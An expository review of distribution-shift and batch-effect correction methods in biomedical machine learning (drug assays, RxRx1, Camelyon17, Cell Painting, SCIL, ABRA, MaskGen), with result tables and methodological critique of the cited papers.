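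| Assay | ERM, accuracy (%) | Best invariant method, accuracy (%) | Random intercept, accuracy (%) | Random intercept, Brier score | Same probability for all, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0 | 88.4 | 90.8 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| PCBA-686979 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.149 | 0.142 |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9 | 72.8 | 86.6 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 0.193 | 0.177 |

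The random-intercept model has the highest accuracy and the lowest Brier score on all four assays. But most molecules in such screens are inactive, though the paper doesn't give the exact shares, so a model that always predicted "inactive" would also have high accuracy, and it would be the same in every run. The random-intercept model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.000 on two of the assays, and its Brier scores are close to those in the last column. These results don't prove that the model ignores molecular structure, but accuracy can't rule it out. AUROC could, because a model that gives every molecule the same probability has an AUROC of 50%.

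The competing methods were also unstable. ERM's accuracy on PCBA-504332 had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, so part of the random-intercept model's lead may be due to poorly trained competitors. The paper's simulations support the random-intercept model more clearly. When each environment added a shift to the outcome, the model's error was almost as low as theoretically possible, while ERM and the invariant methods did considerably worse.

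### Molecules with extreme properties

Environment labels don't help with some distribution shifts. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict property values outside their training range, as a search for molecules with record-breaking properties requires. They held out the molecules with the rarest values of ten properties, such as density, heat capacity and dipole moment. Using ranges of the property as environments wouldn't help, because the environment would then largely determine the value to be predicted.

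None of the 15 models generalised well on all ten properties. The best model's average error was three times as high on the held-out extremes as on ordinary test molecules. Disagreements between laboratories can't explain the errors, because the property values come from quantum-chemical calculations. Many models distinguished the extreme molecules from ordinary ones but predicted values near the edge of the training range.

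How much the error grows on out-of-distribution molecules depends on the property being predicted. For models that use a molecule's three-dimensional shape, the average error roughly doubled for density but rose almost sixfold for the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that models fail on such electronic properties because their inputs don't describe the electrons explicitly.

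Pretraining on large collections of molecules didn't solve this. It lowered the error of three chemical language models on ordinary test molecules by 12% to 35%, but didn't significantly improve their predictions on the extremes. Antoniuk and colleagues also tried pretraining a model on one property of all the molecules, including those held out for the test, and then training it on another. This improved predictions when the two properties were strongly correlated and worsened them otherwise.

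## Cell images and hospital slides, where labels come free

Published drug records often leave out the conditions that would define a useful environment, but in image-based screening the environment labels exist before any images are taken. A laboratory grows cells in plates with hundreds of small wells, treats each well with, for example, a drug or a molecule that silences a gene, and photographs the cells under a microscope. Usually nobody can tell from a photograph which treatment the cells received. The laboratory looks it up from the plate number and well position, so it can't assign the class labels without having the environment labels.

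Screening laboratories need these records because of *batch effects*, which are differences between groups of samples that come from processing rather than biology. Arevalo, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling*, mention that lamp intensity, stain concentration and cell growth drift even within one laboratory. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* names dates, instruments and operators as the information that correction relies on. Tissue slides also come with a label, the hospital that supplied them.

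### RxRx1 and Camelyon17

*RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad et al., 2023) describes a dataset made for studying batch effects. The biotechnology company Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times, at least a week apart, on four types of human cell. Each run used four plates with 308 usable wells each and applied 1,108 treatments, one per well. Each treatment is a short piece of RNA that suppresses a particular gene. Every plate also had 30 control treatments and an untreated well. Two images were taken per well, for a total of 125,510. The task is to identify the treatment in images from runs that the model hasn't trained on.

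Camelyon17 has 455,954 small patches from tissue slides at five hospitals, three of which supply the training data. The task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so a model can learn stain colour as a shortcut.

Both datasets are part of the WILDS benchmark by Koh and colleagues, which keeps only three of RxRx1's six colour channels. The table gives percentage accuracy for ERM and three methods that use environment labels in training. The RxRx1 figures come from the WILDS leaderboard, as reproduced in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The Camelyon17 figures come from *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (Makino, Park and colleagues, 2025), which takes most of them from the same leaderboard.

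| Method | RxRx1, familiar runs | RxRx1, new runs | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9 | 29.9 | 65.8 ± 4.9 |
| CORAL | 34.0 | 28.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 22.5 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| IRM | 9.9 | 8.2 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |

On RxRx1, all three methods did worse than ERM, although the labels were correct and complete. The structure of the data may partly explain why. The WILDS version splits each well's two images between the training set and the test set for familiar runs, so a training run contains just one image of most treatments. This gives IRM very little data for comparing runs. Group DRO gives the most weight to the run with the highest loss, which is probably one with U2OS bone-cancer cells. In Tong and colleagues' tests, ERM correctly classified 8.7% of U2OS images, compared with 40.7% of images of HUVEC cells, which come from the umbilical vein. Only 3 of the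 33 training runs use U2OS, so concentrating on them does little for the other cell types.

On Camelyon17, Group DRO and IRM scored slightly above ERM, but by less than the variation between training runs.

### ERM after DomainBed

These results fit a 2020 finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They built DomainBed, a suite of image datasets on which every method gets the same chance to tune its settings, and no method that used environment labels consistently beat ERM on it.

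On RxRx1, the finding still mostly holds. In the leaderboard in Tong and colleagues' March 2026 paper, two versions of IRMX, a later relative of IRM, score 28.7% and 28.8% on new runs, just below ERM's 29.9%. ERM with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their class labels to match, scores 38.4%. That one change to the training images adds 8.5 points to ERM's score, more than any of the invariance penalties. Tong and colleagues' own method, ABRA, has the best score at 39.6%, only 1.2 points above ERM with CutMix.

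Makino and colleagues' method penalises a model for encoding the environment. On PACS and VLCS, two image collections in DomainBed, strengthening the penalty did not improve accuracy in new environments. Their explanation draws on an earlier study of 172 datasets, in which accuracy in familiar environments and accuracy in new ones often rose together. When they do, an ERM model chosen for its accuracy on familiar data is also a good choice for new data, and an invariance penalty has little to fix. Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions, because models that do better at the training hospitals tend to do worse elsewhere.

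### Using the batch label at test time

Sypetkowski and colleagues tested a way of using batch labels that did help. *Adaptive batch normalisation* (AdaBN) relies on the fact that many neural networks already standardise their internal features, by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. An ordinary network uses values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training data when it classifies new images. AdaBN computes them separately for each experimental run, including new ones:

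$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}.$$

If a new run's images are all slightly brighter, $\mu_{\text{run}}$ rises too, and subtracting it removes the difference. This requires knowing which images belong to the run, but not their treatment labels.

They compared AdaBN with gradient reversal, the adversarial alignment method that trains the features to keep a second network from identifying the environment. The last column shows how often a classifier could identify the run from the features; random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. All figures are for the full six-channel images.

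| Method | New runs (%) | Familiar runs (%) | Run identified from features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.1 | 91.1 | 59.2 |
| Gradient reversal | 71.2 | 89.1 | 1.8 |
| AdaBN | 87.1 | 91.1 | 16.4 |
| Both | 86.2 | 90.2 | 2.3 |

AdaBN closed three quarters of the gap between new and familiar runs. Gradient reversal hid the run almost perfectly in the features but made the predictions worse. One possible reason is that each run used a single cell type. A classifier given only the cell type could identify the run about 8% of the time (4 of 51), so features that let a classifier identify it only 1.8% of the time must hide the cell type too. The same treatment can look different in liver cells and retinal cells, so accurate predictions may require that information.

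Gradient reversal also hid which run an image came from only when the model had trained on that run. When Sypetkowski and colleagues plotted the model's features for new runs, the images still clustered by run.

### Batch correction for Cell Painting

Many laboratories use software to measure thousands of properties of each cell, such as size and texture, instead of training a network on the images. They then correct these measurements for batch effects. Arevalo and colleagues compared ten correction methods on images made with Cell Painting, a procedure that stains eight parts of the cell with six dyes. In *A Decade in a Systematic Review*, Seal, Trapotsi and colleagues (2024) put the number of methods in this comparison at seven, presumably because they cite an earlier version.

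The data came from a consortium of twelve laboratories that shared compounds and deliberately used different equipment. Arevalo and colleagues averaged the measurements over all the cells in each well and set up five scenarios.

| Scenario | Laboratories | Microscope types | Runs | Compounds | Batch label used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 302 | Run |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 43 | 302 | Laboratory |
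| 3 | 3 | 1 | 43 | 82,278 | Laboratory |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 46 | 302 | Laboratory |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 82,412 | Laboratory |

Each method received two scores, one for how well it mixed the batches and one for how well it kept wells with the same compound together. Both are necessary because a method could remove every batch effect by making all wells identical. The second score counted for 60% of the total.

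In the first scenario, all ten methods did about equally well, and ordinary preprocessing had already removed most of the batch effects. Their performance differed once the data came from several laboratories. Harmony and Seurat RPCA ranked among the top three in every scenario and ran quickly. A slower variant, Seurat CCA, scored higher overall, but Arevalo and colleagues estimate that it would take 17 days to process the consortium's full dataset.

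They didn't test why Harmony does well, but its method suggests an explanation. Harmony alternates between grouping similar wells into clusters that contain as many different batches as possible and correcting the batch differences within each cluster. If a change of microscope affects dying cells differently from healthy ones, Harmony can correct each effect separately. The Seurat methods also correct locally, by matching wells in one batch with their most similar counterparts in another. Combat, one of the weaker methods in the later scenarios, instead fits an additive and a multiplicative batch effect with linear models.

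Nine of the ten methods need batch labels, and one of these, DESC, also needs labels for the biological variable of interest. The tenth, Sphering, instead needs untreated control wells in every batch. It measures how these wells vary and rescales all the data to remove that variation, on the assumption that differences between untreated wells are purely technical.

Each well was labelled with its plate, run, laboratory and microscope, but the methods corrected for only one of these at a time, so Arevalo and colleagues had to choose. In the last two scenarios they corrected by laboratory, although the microscopes caused the largest differences. They suggest correcting in stages, first across plates and then across runs. No method removed the batch effects adequately when there were thousands of compounds and several types of microscope.

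Harmony must also reprocess the whole dataset whenever someone adds a batch. A laboratory that wants to compare a few new plates with the public data would have to recompute all the public profiles, which would change them slightly.

### SCIL on 26 million cells

Makino and colleagues built environment labels into the training of the features themselves. Their method, supervised contrastive invariance learning (SCIL), turns each image into a point on a sphere and pulls together the points of images with the same class label. A penalty with strength $\alpha$ discourages points from clustering by environment. For a training batch of $B$ images it is

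$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\left|\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{same}(i)} \ell_{ip} \;-\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{other}(i)} \ell_{iq}\;\right|,$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the logarithm of a probability that rises with the similarity of images $i$ and $j$. The first inner sum covers images from the same environment as $i$, and the second covers images from the others.

One SCIL experiment used 26 million images of single cells from one laboratory. Each cell had received one of 5,050 genetic treatments, and the environments were the 34 wells that held the cells. The test for remaining biological signal used CORUM, a database of proteins that work together in complexes. If two genes contribute to the same complex, suppressing either should change cells in similar ways, so the features for the two treatments should be close. The test for batch effects used a linear classifier trained to identify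 the well from the features.

SCIL's features predicted the CORUM complexes better than those of four other methods, and the classifier was less accurate at identifying the well from them. These results appear in a chart, and the main text doesn't quantify either difference. A linear classifier may also miss traces of the well that a more flexible one would detect.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed to this result. SCIL trained with the treatment labels, while two of its competitors, a set of standard measurements from image-analysis software and a plain autoencoder, didn't use them. Some of SCIL's advantage on CORUM could therefore come from the labels rather than the penalty. The chart doesn't include SCIL with $\alpha = 0$, which would show what the penalty adds.

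Makino and colleagues also prove that the penalty means something different with more than two environments. The two inner sums are equal for equally matched images only if both cover the same number of images. With 2,048 cells spread evenly over 34 wells, each cell is compared with about 59 others from its own well and 1,988 from other wells. For the sums to be equal, the average $\ell$ within the well would have to be about 34 times as negative as the average outside it. This is impossible under SCIL's settings, which don't allow two values of $\ell$ for the same cell to differ by more than 20. The penalty therefore stays above zero and continues to affect training even when the features contain no information about the well.

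### The choice of $\alpha$

For the cell images, Makino and colleagues report $\alpha = 1$. They also ran SCIL on Camelyon17 and a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST with white test digits. There they report $\alpha = 192$, which they chose after looking at the test results.

| Method | Coloured digits (%) | Camelyon17 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| SCIL, $\alpha = 0$ | 25.5 | 61.9 |
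| SCIL, $\alpha = 192$ | 82.9 | 72.7 |

Choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy on familiar data gives $\alpha = 0$, because every increase in $\alpha$ lowers that accuracy. A user following this rule would do worse than ERM on both datasets. Makino and colleagues say their value of 192 only illustrates the trade-off. They suggest choosing $\alpha$ by leaving out one training environment at a time, which they haven't tested. On Camelyon17, that would require hospital labels for choosing $\alpha$ as well as for training.

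### ABRA and MaskGen

ABRA, Tong and colleagues' method, invents difficult batches during training. It takes images from a single plate and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each internal feature, as AdaBN does. It then changes both:

$$h' = (\sigma + \varepsilon_\sigma K_\sigma)\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + (\mu + \varepsilon_\mu K_\mu).$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the $K$ terms set how far each feature can move. Training alternates between two steps. ABRA first adjusts $K$ to make the network's errors as large as possible, which simulates an especially bad batch. It then fixes $K$ and trains the network to recognise the treatments from both the original and the altered features. A penalty keeps the two sets of predictions similar.

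ABRA needs plate labels for the whole training set because training draws each group of images from a single plate, although Tong and colleagues say that it doesn't rely on explicit domain labels. At test time, ABRA can classify a single image without knowing its plate. It can also use AdaBN, which does require the plate label.

| Method | Needs plate labels in training | Needs plate labels at test time | RxRx1, new runs (%) | WILDS version, new runs (%) |
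|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 70.3 | 28.7 |
| ABRA | Yes | No | 74.6 | 39.6 |
| AdaBN | Yes | Yes | 86.0 | 40.4 |
| ABRA with AdaBN | Yes | Yes | 87.0 | 39.3 |

On the full images, using plate labels at test time improved accuracy far more than ABRA's invented batches did, but this gain depends on having enough images from the plate. With only eight images at a time, the estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were too noisy and accuracy fell sharply. On the WILDS version, most of ABRA's large lead over ERM disappears when ERM also uses CutMix, as ABRA does (the leaderboard lists ERM with CutMix at 38.4%).

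Tong and colleagues don't explain how they selected ABRA's settings. They probably compared designs, such as where in the network to alter the features, on the test set, because the best design scored 39.6%, exactly ABRA's final test score on new runs. On the validation set, ABRA scored 22.6% and ERM with CutMix scored 23.6%, so selecting by validation accuracy would have favored ERM with CutMix.

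*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, April 2026) proposes MaskGen, a method for outlining organs, vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. MaskGen is designed for data without environment labels. Diaz and colleagues argue that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant records of how each scan was made.

MaskGen takes its stable features from another network, anatomix, which learned from synthetic scans to produce similar features regardless of the type of scanner. The segmentation model receives both the original scan and these features. Because it would otherwise rely on the scan's brightness values, which work well on familiar data, MaskGen blanks out a random share of the inputs at each training step. The model must then learn to use the stable features when the scan is missing. Using only the stable features would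 discard useful detail. On abdominal scans, doing so gave a validation score of 64.4, compared with 67.4 when the model received both inputs with three quarters of them blanked out.

The scores below are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. The strongest competitor, GIN+IPA, trains on heavily distorted scans.

| Change between training and test | ERM | GIN+IPA | MaskGen |
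|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Heart, mild to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen, new MRI phase | 25.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

MaskGen uses no environment labels in training. Diaz and colleagues chose the share of blanked inputs separately for each dataset, using a validation set with correct outlines. The validation scores are close to the scores on the new type of scan (67.4 and 67.5 for the first row), which suggests that the validation scans are also of the new type. If so, choosing the share required knowing which scans were of that type. This matters little for MaskGen's ranking, because it also beat the competitors with the share fixed at one half.

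ABRA's and MaskGen's scores aren't comparable, since they come from different tasks, and Diaz and colleagues left out methods that require environment labels. In several of their tests, such labels couldn't have helped. When every training scan is a CT scan, they all have the same scan-type label. The prostate scans come from several hospitals, so hospital labels might have helped, but ERM already scored 83.0 without them.

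### When each treatment has its own batch

Even correct batch labels can't separate treatment effects from batch effects when each treatment is run in its own batch. As with the drug assays, we can model each measurement as the sum of a true effect $t$, a shift $b$ shared by the whole batch, and random error. If a laboratory runs treatment 1 only in batch 1 and treatment 2 only in batch 2, it can estimate only the sums $t_1 + b_1$ and $t_2 + b_2$. If the averages are 10 and 15, the second treatment may be stronger by 5, or the second batch may read 5 too high, and more measurements of the same kind can't show which is true. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* gives an example with four treatments in four batches and describes this arrangement as extreme but not uncommon.

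All the methods that use batch labels fail when batch and treatment coincide. AdaBN subtracts the batch's mean, which then includes the treatment's effect. Gradient reversal can't remove information about the batch without also removing information about the treatment. ERM appears to do very well, because it can identify the treatment by recognising the batch. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes several clinical studies in which batch and biology coincided perfectly. Their machine-learning models were highly accurate in training, but researchers later abandoned both the data and the conclusions.

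The solution has to come from the design of the experiment. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* explains that earlier correction methods work only if every batch contains samples from every biological group. Its method uses identical reference samples in each batch. If the reference has effect $t_0$, subtracting its measurement cancels the batch's shift, as with two compounds in the same assay. This leaves $t_1 - t_0$ and $t_2 - t_0$, which can be compared if each batch shifts treated and reference samples equally.

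Batch labels are harder to use when each batch contains different patients. In *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays*, the batches had no patients or reference sample in common. The researchers could measure how much the batches differed, but not how much of the difference came from the instruments and how much from the patients. Hospital labels have the same weakness. Makino and colleagues warn that hospitals differ in their patients and in how common a disease is, so removing everything related to the hospital may remove medical information.

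RxRx1 avoids the problem at the level of runs, since every run includes every treatment. This is also why AdaBN works so well on it, because the average over a run always covers the same treatments and a change in it reflects the batch or the cell type. Individual plates don't include every treatment. For practical reasons, Recursion divided the treatments into four fixed sets of 277 and put one set on each plate. Comparing treatments from different sets therefore requires the shared controls or an average over many runs. The fixed sets also provide a shortcut, since a program that works out which set is on a plate only has to choose among 277 treatments instead of 1,108.

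Wells can't serve as environments in RxRx1, because each holds a single treatment. They could serve as environments in SCIL's screen, where each well held cells given many treatments. If the treatments were evenly spread, each well had about 150 cells per treatment.

Partial overlap between treatment and batch is easier to correct. Suppose the first batch has eight treated samples and two untreated, and the second has two treated and eight untreated. If measurements in the first batch are 5 too high and the treatment does nothing, the treated samples will average 3 more than the untreated ones. Comparing treated and untreated samples within each batch removes this false difference and requires only the batch labels.

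The repair makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the within-batch comparison has a standard error of 0.56. A researcher who corrects the data first and then analyses them as 20 ordinary samples will calculate a standard error of 0.45 and be too confident in the result. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* warns about this kind of mistake.
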